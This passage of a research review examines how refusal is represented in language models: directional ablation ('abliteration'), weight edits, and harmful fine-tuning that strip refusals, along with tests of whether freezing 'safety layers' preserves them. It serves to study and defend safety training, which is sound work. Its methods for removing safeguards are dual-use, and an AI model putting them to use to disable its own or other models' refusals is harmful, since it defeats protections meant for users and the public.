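Young corrected one direction-based method for this leak. Refusal fell by a further 4.2 points in Gemma 2, 19.9 in Gemma 4, 3.1 in OLMo 2 and 7.5 in Olmo 3.1. Leakage therefore explains some of the remaining refusal, but not the gap between the OLMo models, which was still 57 points with this method. The Gemma 4 figure is hard to interpret because the corrected edit also lowered the model's average score on the ability tests by 21 points, and that damage alone could reduce refusal.

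Unlike their predecessors, the newer Qwen models also have many attention layers that carry information from token to token in a compressed running state, as a recurrent network does. Young suggests that this state could hold refusal information that a direction in the residual stream doesn't capture, but did not test this idea.

### Self-repair or spare copies?

Self-repair is an appealing explanation because researchers have seen it in other settings. Young cites McGrath and colleagues, who found that later layers partly compensated for the removal of an earlier component and named this the Hydra effect. A model that compensates more would keep more of its refusals after the same edit.

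How much self-repair is possible depends on the edit. If an edit removes the direction from everything that writes to the residual stream, and nothing leaks through normalisation, later layers can't restore the signal along that direction and would have to use another. If an edit changes only 30% of the layers, the other 70% can still write the original direction again. Self-repair is therefore a more plausible explanation for the flat curves that Hadetskyi and colleagues found than for refusals that survive an edit to every layer.

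The evidence for self-repair of refusal itself is thin. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports that steering a single attention head in a Gemma model did little to make it refuse more attacks, and attributes this to the Hydra effect. But the other heads had similar effects on refusal to begin with, so they may have kept working as before. Telling self-repair apart from spare copies would require measuring how much of the refusal signal the other components write before and after the intervention. An increase would mean they are compensating, while no change would mean the model had copies all along. Young did not measure this either.

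### More directions, or a better estimate?

One of the direction-based methods Young tested removes up to four directions, while the other two used on every pair remove one each. In Olmo 3.1, the four-direction method left a refusal rate of 41.7%, compared with 65.0% and 68.3% for the single-direction methods, as we would expect if refusal in this model uses several directions. In Gemma 4, however, the four-direction method left 67.8% and one of the single-direction methods left only 40.4%, so how a method chooses and removes its directions can matter more than how many it removes.

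The other single-direction method left Gemma 4 refusing 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than before the edit, while ARA left it refusing 0.6%. Someone who tried only the first method would have concluded that Gemma 4 was extremely resistant. Young did not establish why the first method failed. One proposed explanation for similar failures in Gemma 3 is that a few coordinates with very large values dominate the difference between the averages, so the estimated direction mostly reflects those coordinates rather than refusal.

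The choice of harmless prompts can also ruin an estimate. In Petrov's experiment, editing any one of six layers was enough to remove refusal when the harmless prompts were general, but no layer worked when they covered the same topics as the harmful prompts.

Petrov argues that matching the topics cancels so much of the difference between the averages that too little remains for the edit to work. But directional ablation usually scales the direction to length 1 first, so the size of the original difference doesn't affect the strength of the edit. A small difference could still make the estimate noisier, because chance differences between the prompts would make up more of it. Whatever the reason, a bad estimate made a model that was easy to edit look completely resistant.

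A similar problem may affect the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, in which the edit did not reduce Qwen3's refusals. They write that they subtracted each group's average from its activations, then took the direction along which the combined activations varied most. But the usual refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, and subtracting them separately removes that difference. If their code followed this description, the edit removed a direction that might have little to do with refusal in some models. The edit worked in others, including Llama 3.3, so the two directions must sometimes overlap.

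### Training the same model in different ways

Applying the same edit to differently trained versions of one model tests the effect of training more directly than comparing released models. In the experiment by Agnihotri and colleagues, the versions that lost many of their refusals were trained on data with neither tags marking harmful text nor example refusals. Adding either one reduced the number of refusals lost, and adding both reduced it most.

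The researchers conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads safety across the model's features, and that training on refusals alone is fragile. Their experiment doesn't directly support either claim, because they didn't measure how widely refusal was spread and didn't test a version that combined example refusals with otherwise ordinary data. They also used only 50 harmful prompts, so a refusal rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

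Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes a specific way in which training data could affect how much refusal survives an edit. Refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". When a model trains on a refusal that starts with token $t$, the gradient pushes its last-layer activation in the direction

$$w_t - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the vector the model uses to score token $k$ as the next word, and $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt gets a push with the same first term. The pushes then mostly line up, and refusal ends up concentrated along one direction.

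To measure this concentration, Labunets used the stable rank of a matrix $M$:

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}$$

The numerator is the total squared size of the matrix, and the denominator is the part that lies along its strongest direction. A stable rank of 1 means the whole matrix lies along a single direction, and higher values mean it is more spread out. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, 2 if half of them do, however varied the rest are, and 16 if there are 16 equally common first tokens.

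In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the activations behind refusal had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Labunets then trained copies of this model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Training stopped at the first checkpoint where a copy refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all copies refused at similar rates before ablation. The copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction reduced their refusals less.

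This is the clearest evidence that the content of refusal training can affect resistance to an edit, because so little else differed between the versions. But it comes from one small model and 40 questions. Labunets also did not try removing several directions at once, so varied openings might only mean that an edit has to remove two or three directions instead of one. Young mentions varied openings as a possible reason for Olmo 3.1's resistance, but did not measure stable rank.

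Stable rank can't be the whole explanation even in OLMo 2. Labunets also compared the versions of the model released after each stage of training. Ablation removed much less refusal after supervised fine-tuning than after the next stage, DPO, even though the refusal direction and its stable rank had hardly changed. This is consistent with the high susceptibility that Hadetskyi and colleagues reported for DPO-trained models, but the two stages also used different data.

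*Beyond Shallow Alignment* adds that the training method can change where in a model refusal takes place. The researchers trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models in three ways: on example refusals, on examples with written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was strongest in a band of layers past the midpoint after training on example refusals or answer pairs, but grew gradually across all the layers after training with reasoning. The base model also mattered. After training on example refusals, one attention head had an unusually large effect in Llama, while many components had similar effects in Gemma. The researchers steered activations rather than editing weights, so they did not test whether an edit would have to cover more layers when the refusal direction builds up gradually.

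### How scoring changes the comparison

A model may also seem resistant, or easy to edit, because of how researchers count its refusals. An edit can change the wording of a refusal without making the model comply, as Liu and colleagues found when they disabled 50 neurons in Qwen3 4B. A search for stock phrases would miss the reworded refusals and count the edit as a success. Young therefore expected phrase searches to find fewer refusals than the judge.

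When the phrase count covered only the first 100 tokens of each reply, as it did during the search, its refusal rate differed from the judge's by an average of 0.5 points across 42 edited models. Errors in both directions largely cancelled out in that average. For individual models, the two rates differed by a mean of 7 points, and the difference was statistically significant for 25 of them. Over full replies, the phrase count gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than the judge's, mainly because long answers that comply often include warnings later on.

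Agreement on single replies was much worse than the averages suggest. Over the full replies, the phrase count and the judge disagreed on 28% of them. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For the edited models, the phrase count and the judge agreed on 72% of replies ($p_o = 0.72$). The phrase count labelled 39.9% of replies as refusals and the judge 31.5%, so they would agree on about 54% by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.39, compared with 0.73 for the unedited models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Phrase matching is therefore less reliable on edited models, where researchers need it most. Two judge models agreed with each other much more closely, with a kappa of 0.82 after editing.

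An error of 7 points could reverse the small differences in the Mistral and Gemma pairs, but not the 37-point increase in the OLMo pair. There is also reason to be careful with the OLMo result, because the Allen Institute for AI developed both WildGuard and the OLMo models and trained them on some of the same prompts. With a judge from another developer, the increase was 32 points.

Broken output has little effect on these figures, because empty, repetitive or garbled replies made up at most 0.6% of any model's replies. However, a reply that isn't a refusal may still not help with the request. One classifier rated 75% of the non-refusals from the edited models in the four larger pairs as harmful, while WildGuard rated only 56% of them as harmful.

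No one checked these labels by hand. In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, two people labelled 200 replies, ten from each of 20 models, and agreed on 195. Labels from ChatGPT-5, the judge the study chose, had a correlation of 0.98 with the human labels. The correlation was 0.75 for phrase matching and negative for one smaller judge. Phrase matching tended to count disclaimers as refusals, and the smaller judges tended to miss refusals that were indirect or came with partial help. Some models also misjudged their own replies. The original 1.7-billion-parameter model and GLM-4 classified nearly all their replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including ones that complied.

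## What remains in a model that no longer refuses?

A model may stop refusing because an edit removed its ability to recognize harm, the link between recognizing harm and refusing, or only the usual wording of refusals. If the model could no longer recognize harm, it would process a request for a bomb recipe much like a request for a cake recipe. If only the link were gone, it would still distinguish the two requests but answer both. If only the usual wording were gone, it would still withhold the bomb recipe.

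In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, models gave unsafe answers after directional ablation, so the method changes more than their wording. It is harder to tell whether ablation removes a model's recognition that a request is harmful or the link between that recognition and refusal.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The main evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that deleted whole layers. The researchers studied three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. In such models, a few fixed tokens after the user's request mark where it ends. When the researchers left these tokens out, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, so refusal seemed to form at these tokens. The researchers therefore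 compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

When a model mistakenly answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the full prompt they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. When a model mistakenly refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the request and those for refused requests by the end of the prompt. Activations at the end of the request therefore mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

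The difference of means at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1 in Llama 2. Removing the refusal direction therefore leaves about 99% of the harmfulness direction's squared length.

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't show that the directions did different things. The team instead asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The table shows the typical answers.

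| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answers just as a change in the model's judgement of harm would. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. The researchers interpret the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the judgement stayed the same, but "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction also produced "No" for the bomb, so it may promote that word regardless of the model's judgement. In a discussion of the paper, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may work at this shallow level by directly producing refusal words. The test therefore shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that changing the refusal direction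 leaves the judgement of harm intact.

The team also found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong. *HARC* (2026) also found separable directions for harm and refusal, but reported that jailbreaks suppress both.

### Is harm still detectable after an edit?

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested models that others had already abliterated. The main experiment compared base, chat and abliterated versions of four small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each version, Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find a direction that separated their activations, then scored new prompts by how far their activations extended along it.

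The measure of success was the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\,(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}})$$

The 12 models had an average score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Each abliterated model scored within 0.003 of its chat version. This is good evidence that the usual edit leaves information about harm in the residual stream, at least in models of about a billion parameters.

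The usual refusal edit leaves most of the information about harm in place, partly because it removes a different direction. Llorente-Saguer looked for harm across all the tokens of a prompt, whereas the refusal direction comes from the last token. In the chat models, the two directions were about 73° apart, and removing the refusal direction left at least 89% of the harm vector's length. Removing the harm direction itself erased much more of the information, and a new direction fitted to what remained reached an average AUROC of only 0.598.

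However, the base models scored almost as well as the others. Models evidently learn to distinguish harmful from harmless text in pretraining, so finding this ability in an edited model doesn't show that any of its safety training survived. (Like the neuron that responded to harm before alignment, this signal may be too small to separate whole activations.) Detecting a signal also doesn't show that the model still uses it. The same caution applies to Zhao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their harm signal.

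### Detection and routing

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, calls the two stages detection and routing. In detection, a model's activations encode a concept, such as political sensitivity. Routing is the learned process that turns a detected concept into a refusal, a slanted answer or a direct one. The study examined political censorship in nine open-weight models, most of them Chinese, so it applies to safety refusals only by analogy.

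Frank first shows that a detection result can easily mislead. A simple classifier perfectly separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls in every model. In Qwen3-8B, it also perfectly separated prompts about food from prompts about technology, and even prompts with randomly assigned labels. With only 48 prompts and thousands of dimensions, a classifier can nearly always separate them. Frank therefore trained it on five political topics and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was between 94% and 100% in eight models, while random labels gave about 50%. Llorente-Saguer's results pass a similar check because they come from prompts that weren't used to find the direction, including prompts from other datasets.

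The evidence about routing is weaker. Frank removed the political direction from the activations of four models and reports that three of them then gave accurate answers. But across 32 replies from those three models, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4, which could easily be due to chance.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but often got its facts wrong. Of 96 replies, 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave the wrong date. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the events is entangled with its censorship. But the edits in this test were much stronger than ordinary ablation, which sets the component along the direction to zero. These edits pushed it far to the opposite side, which could have damaged the model's recall of facts in other ways.

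Yi 1.5 9B may be an example of detection without routing. Its activations distinguished political prompts, yet it refused none of them in English and only one of 16 in Chinese. However, Frank left it out of the main results because of problems with its data. Frank also found that small samples could be very misleading. In a separate screen of 46 models, the gap between Kimi K2's censorship rates for Chinese topics and comparable Western ones appeared to be 88 points with eight prompts, but was only 9 points with 32.

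### What training changes in the weights

Two studies from 2024 offered early explanations of how safety training can leave a harmful capability in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2 7B produce less toxic language. In GPT-2, the output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

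Each neuron $i$ has a vector $k_i$ that determines when it responds and a vector $v_i$ that it adds to the residual stream. The function $\sigma$ keeps the contribution near zero unless $x$ points far enough along $k_i$. The researchers found that some $v_i$ promoted insults and obscenities.

DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the vectors that promoted toxic words hardly changed. Instead, tiny changes across many layers shifted the residual stream so that it triggered those vectors less. Making just seven of the toxic neurons respond more easily raised the score back to 0.458. In Llama 2, DPO lowered the score from 0.359 to 0.138, and the most effective way of reactivating the toxic neurons raised it to only 0.244, about halfway back.

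Later work found this explanation incomplete. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributes only 31.8% of the fall in toxicity to switching off toxic neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2025) puts the share at between 2.5% and 24% across four models, and attributes the effect to shifts spread across all the MLP neurons. The toxic vectors remain after DPO, but bypassing them is only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity.

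Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied refusal in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with the things to apply it to, much as "design" can go with "bicycle" or "bomb". Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination, and the models learned to answer unsafe inputs with a special empty token. The researchers then examined how safety training had changed the MLP weights:

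$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

The weight change from training, $\Delta W$, was small and strongly affected unsafe inputs while barely affecting safe ones. Its output lay mostly along directions that the original weights hardly used, which moved unsafe inputs into a separate group. Scaling $\Delta W$ beyond its trained size made the models more resistant to jailbreaks.

The team found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but for those models they compared the pretrained and chat versions. These versions differ in everything learned during post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

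In Jain and colleagues' artificial setup, inputs that got past the safety training produced activations like those of safe inputs. This seems to contradict the finding that some jailbreaks leave the harm signal intact, but both results could be right, because Jain and colleagues measured activations from the end of the input onwards, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly a refusal signal.

### The superficial safety alignment hypothesis

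In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) start from the premise that a model able to carry out a harmful request must already have the necessary knowledge and reasoning. They argue that safety training teaches such a model only to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. They adapted the idea from an earlier hypothesis that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining, while alignment teaches them which style of answer to use.

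Li and Kim first looked for this choice in the activations of three Llama models. They compared the activations for a harmful request alone with those for the same request followed by the start of either a refusal or a compliant answer. The activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal in models with safety training, and closer to those for the compliant answer in models trained only to follow instructions. They call this evidence "necessary but not enough", because safety training might also make subtler changes that the hypothesis leaves out.

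They also removed the units that mattered for safety but not for general ability, which made up about 1.3% of Llama 2 7B's units and 1.4% of Llama 3 8B's. The table shows how often attacks succeeded afterward, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request).

| Model | With system prompt | Without system prompt | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% → 19% | 18% → 84% | 58.3% → 56.9% |
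| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 80% | 29% → 93% | 61.2% → 57.6% |

This is a necessity test, so it doesn't show that these units are enough to produce refusal. Li and Kim acknowledge the distinction, and found that most of the units in Llama 2 contributed to both safety and general ability. A better test would train refusal into only a small set of units. They did something similar by training only about 20% of an older Llama model's units, but to follow instructions in general, not to refuse.

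Several findings would count against the hypothesis. If safety training erased dangerous knowledge, removing refusal would leave a model less capable of harmful tasks than it was before the training. If the training taught the model new distinctions between harmful and harmless requests, the base model should be much worse at telling them apart, but Llorente-Saguer did not find this in small models. And if refusal required many separate judgements, no single edit should remove most of it. The categories of refusal that survived editing in GLM-5.3-Flash fit this last possibility better than a single choice between refusing and complying. However, the hypothesis allows for reserve ways of refusing, so its supporters could count almost any surviving refusal as one of them. Surviving refusals could refute the hypothesis only if it limited how many reserves a model can have.

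### Compliance and competence

A model that no longer refuses a task may still do it badly. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) measured refusal and task performance separately in three small Qwen2.5 models with up to three billion parameters. Their test had 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, along with 20 general tasks and ten requests for misuse. They removed the refusal direction from activations while the models ran, without changing the weights.

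| Condition | Security score | Security tasks refused | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.46 | 17% | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction increased unsafe compliance from about 3 to 14 of the 30 replies to misuse requests, but hardly improved the security score. The original models refused only 17% of the security tasks, so solving all of those would have raised the score by at most about 0.17. In a smaller pilot, the same kind of edit lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12.

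Fine-tuning on 240 security examples raised the score by 0.41, much more than the loss of refusals could explain. The models must have learned something about the tasks or about what form of answer scored well. The researchers also checked four code repairs by running them. The pass rate was 25% for the original models, 25% after the refusal direction was removed, and 50% after fine-tuning.

The unsafe compliance score similarly counts replies that don't refuse and that contain procedural language, without checking whether the procedure would work. These models are also small, and the same edit might expose more harmful knowledge in a larger one. Estimating the danger of an edited model therefore requires testing whether its answers to harmful requests would work, as well as measuring how often it refuses.

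### Honesty and other trained values

Post-training also aims to make models honest, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether honesty survives a refusal edit. TruthfulQA scores fell after ablation, which may be a warning sign, but the drop may reflect a change in how the models handle sensitive subjects rather than a general loss of honesty. Frank's results on factual accuracy are more relevant. Accuracy barely changed in three models after the edit, while Qwen3-8B gave many false answers. Those answers could reflect lost knowledge as easily as lost honesty, and neither result comes from removing safety refusals.

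Frank's tests of unedited models show that other trained behaviour can remain in models that don't refuse. Two Qwen3.5 models refused none of 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, but a judge model gave their answers the highest possible score for following the Chinese government's narrative. A count of refusals alone would have classed both models as uncensored. The judge's exact score is doubtful because it tended to see political slant more often than human raters did.

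## Does protecting the layers where refusal is found keep it in place?

Some researchers have proposed that if particular layers carry refusal, freezing them (keeping their weights fixed during further training) should preserve it. Research on how models store facts gives a reason to doubt the underlying assumption that finding where a behaviour arises also shows where to protect it.

### Locating a fact and editing it

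In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps researchers change it. They used a kind of activation patching to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes.

The researchers first recorded the model's activations on prompts such as "Paris is located in". They then added random noise to the vectors for "Paris", which made the correct answer less likely, and copied some of the recorded activations back in, covering one token and a few neighbouring layers at a time. The tracing effect measures how far this restored the probability of the correct answer $o$:

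$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid \text{noise, clean activations restored}) - p(o \mid \text{noise})$$

A large tracing effect at a layer suggests that the layer's activations carry the fact. The team then edited the MLP weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. How well these edits worked was almost unrelated to the size of the tracing effect, although we would expect them to work best where the effect was large. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the editing method's usual target, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

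With this method, edits worked well at every layer tested except the last, which left little variance for the tracing effect to explain. But the team found similar results with three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, the one most similar to removing refusal. The tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that editing one layer can override what other layers contribute about a fact, because information accumulates across layers. If refusal works the same way, freezing the layers that produce it might not protect it, even if researchers have identified them correctly, because training could change the other layers enough to override the frozen ones.

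### The proposal to freeze safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposed freezing the band of middle layers its search had found and fine-tuning only the rest. The researchers call this safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT). They report that it preserved much more of the models' safety than fine-tuning every layer did, with similar performance on the new task.

How much protection this implies depends on the fine-tuning data. The abstract of the first version, *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024), describes the threat as fine-tuning on ordinary data or on "non-malicious backdoor data", which teaches a model to respond differently to a hidden trigger. Baek's seminar slides on the published version list four scenarios, including one with openly harmful data. Harmful data is a harder test, and the result could depend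 on how many harmful examples are used.

Wei and colleagues had earlier found that freezing gave little protection. They froze the weights that scored highest for safety in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned the model on general instructions. With ten training examples, freezing about two-thirds of the weights lowered compliance with harmful requests from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it lowered compliance only from 94% to 89%, and freezing about half the weights made no difference.

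Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning created new routes around the frozen weights. Li, Su and colleagues, who had tried to reproduce the safety layers, propose that other neurons might take over the function of frozen ones. Neither team tested its explanation. Wei and colleagues froze weights scattered across every layer, so freezing whole layers might have worked better.

### Finding the transition depth

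Lee, Lee and colleagues (not the team that studied toxicity in GPT-2) ran the most thorough test of freezing in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026). They fine-tuned six chat models from four families on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, repeated each experiment three times, and tested refusal on separate prompts.

To locate the damage, they ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for every new token of the answer. The damaged model's later layers then processed these clean activations. If $R(\ell)$ is the refusal rate after replacing the activations at layer $\ell$, and $R_{\text{max}}$ is the rate after replacing them at the last layer, the transition depth is

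$$\ell^* = \min \{\ell : R(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{max}}\}$$

The change was abrupt. In Llama 3.1 8B, clean activations restored refusal to at most 5% at layer 12, but to between 77% and 91% at layer 15 (counting layers from 0). Using a quarter or three-quarters of the maximum as the threshold, instead of half, gave the same transition depth.

To check whether inserted activations made the model refuse simply by disrupting it, the team took clean activations from a different prompt. Activations from a harmless prompt never raised refusal above 10%, while those from another harmful prompt restored about half of it in the middle layers and nearly all of it at layer 27. The inserted activations evidently carried information that the damaged model used to refuse.

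The experiment shows that the later layers could still turn the clean activations at layer 15 into a refusal, even though fine-tuning had changed those layers too. It doesn't show that layer 15 itself produces refusal, because the activations there include the output of every earlier layer.

The transition depth also depends on how many harmful examples the model is trained on, so it can't be a fixed measure of how deeply a model's alignment is embedded. In Llama, it moved from about 38% of the way through the layers after five harmful examples to 53% after 100. In every model, it was deeper at 100 examples than at the smallest number that had removed refusal, although it did not change between 50 and 100.

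The transition depth also does not mark where the original model finishes writing its refusal direction. The team estimated that point in four models by ablating the direction from different layers onwards. The point was above the transition depth in two models and below it in the other two. Ablating the direction at the final layer alone was enough to end refusal, so the direction still mattered there.

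### Freezing up to the transition

Lee and colleagues then froze all the layers from the input up to the measured transition and repeated the harmful fine-tuning, so it could change only the layers above. The table shows the results with 100 harmful examples, and its ranges cover the three repetitions.

| Model | Layers | Transition, nothing frozen | Layers frozen | Refusal before fine-tuning | Refusal after fine-tuning with frozen layers | Transition with frozen layers |
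|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 15 | 0–17 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 27–28 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 32 | 15 | 0–15 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 15–18 | 0–16 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 18 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 19 | 0–20 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 31 | 0–31 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 35–40 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 48 | 36–40 | 0–39 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 43 |

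Freezing between 50% and 83% of the layers preserved almost no explicit refusals. In Llama, freezing 18 of the 32 layers left the refusal rate as low as it was with none frozen.

These runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the weights. SPPFT trains the unfrozen weights directly, so the team tried that too and again found a refusal rate of at most 1% in Llama. They also froze the exact bands that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* had reported for its four models. Refusal fell from above 92% to between 0% and 19%, and the published band didn't clearly do better than an equally wide band elsewhere in any of the models. This is strong evidence that freezing those bands doesn't protect refusal when a model is trained on 100 openly harmful examples, but it doesn't contradict the original results for ordinary data.

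The toy example shows how refusal can disappear even though the frozen layers contribute as much to it as before. Layer 2 supplied 3.4 of the 7.0 total along the refusal direction, and the model refused at any total above 2. If a defender freezes everything except layer 2, training can't reduce the 3.6 from the embedding and layer 1, but it can change layer 2's contribution from 3.4 to −2. The total is then 1.6, which is below the threshold, so the model complies.

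Something similar must have happened in Llama. Layers 0 to 17 were frozen, so they produced the same activations as in the original model on the same text, but the retrained upper layers no longer turned those activations into a refusal. The frozen layers may still have been necessary for refusal, but they weren't enough to guarantee it.

### Where the damage moved

The new transition in Llama was at layer 27 or 28, about ten layers above layer 17, the last frozen one. It had to be somewhere above the frozen layers, because the two models are identical there and replacing activations changes nothing. But if training had simply damaged the first layers it could change, clean activations would have restored refusal soon after layer 17. Instead, they had almost no effect at layers 18, 21 and 24.

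The team varied the number of frozen layers. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15. Freezing layers 0 to 11 left it there in one repetition and moved it to layer 18 in the other two. Once the frozen region covered the original transition, the damage appeared in much higher layers. As the team froze more layers, the total size of the weight change fell to 0.55 times its value with no layers frozen, while the average change to each trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times. Training seems to have compensated for the frozen layers partly by changing the others more.

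They also patched in reverse, copying activations from the damaged Llama model into the original. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this lowered refusal from at least 93% to zero, while activations from a model with harmless fine-tuning left it at 70% or more. Patching in both directions therefore points to damage in the same upper layers.

The evidence that the damage moves far comes mainly from Llama. In Tulu and the smaller OLMo model, the new transition was only two layers above the frozen region, and Llama was the only model in which the team varied the frozen region step by step. All the harmful examples came from one dataset. The evidence that freezing fails at 100 examples is much stronger than the evidence for how far the damage moves.

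### When freezing helps

Freezing worked much better against small amounts of harmful data. After five harmful examples, Llama still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with layers 0 to 17 frozen, but at most 5% with nothing frozen. Freezing the same number of layers at the output end kept refusal at only 16% to 24%, so the choice of layers mattered. The protection still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

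Results for the other models varied. With 25 harmful examples, freezing the layers where refusal is found kept refusal near its original level in OLMo 2 7B and preserved part of it in Tulu and Qwen. The test in Yi was inconclusive because freezing the layers at the opposite end of the model worked almost as well. OLMo 2 13B couldn't be tested with only five or ten harmful examples, because these didn't remove its refusals even when no layers were frozen.

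A company that lets customers fine-tune its models is more likely to receive data that is only partly harmful. When 5% of 100 training examples were harmful, freezing kept Llama's refusal rate between 74% and 92%, and the model still learned the intended task. When 15% were harmful, refusal fell to between 8% and 14%. Freezing could therefore help a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it can't stop someone who deliberately includes more. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that other defences that constrain a model's weights also became much less effective as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 30%.

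Refusal rates also understate what freezing preserved at 100 examples. Lee and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases and excluding incoherent ones. They also used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to judge whether each reply was unsafe. Freezing lowered the share of unsafe replies in all six models, slightly in Llama (from 94–98% to 89–92%) but greatly in OLMo 2 13B (from 89–95% to 23–63%). Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model had much less effect.

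Across the six models, safe replies with no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30% of all replies. Nearly all of these were fluent, and two-thirds included a legal or ethical warning. One model began by repeating a request for data-stealing software, then called the idea illegal and unethical. As with the 50 neurons in Qwen3 4B, changing the usual form of refusal did not always make a model give harmful help.

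### Letting only the last layers change

Lee and colleagues also froze everything except the last one or two layers. The table again shows results with 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Refusal, last two layers trainable | Refusal, last layer trainable | Unsafe replies, last layer trainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.45–0.62 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.01–0.04 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.51–0.61 |
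| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.06–0.13 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.01–0.06 | 0.06–0.11 | 0.29–0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.33–0.50 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.03–0.05 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.71–0.78 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.00 |

In four models, changing a single layer removed nearly all explicit refusals. But Qwen almost never gave an unsafe reply, so its last layer seems to control mainly how it words a refusal. Llama and Tulu gave unsafe replies about half the time, which shows that a change at the very end of a network can affect more than the wording.

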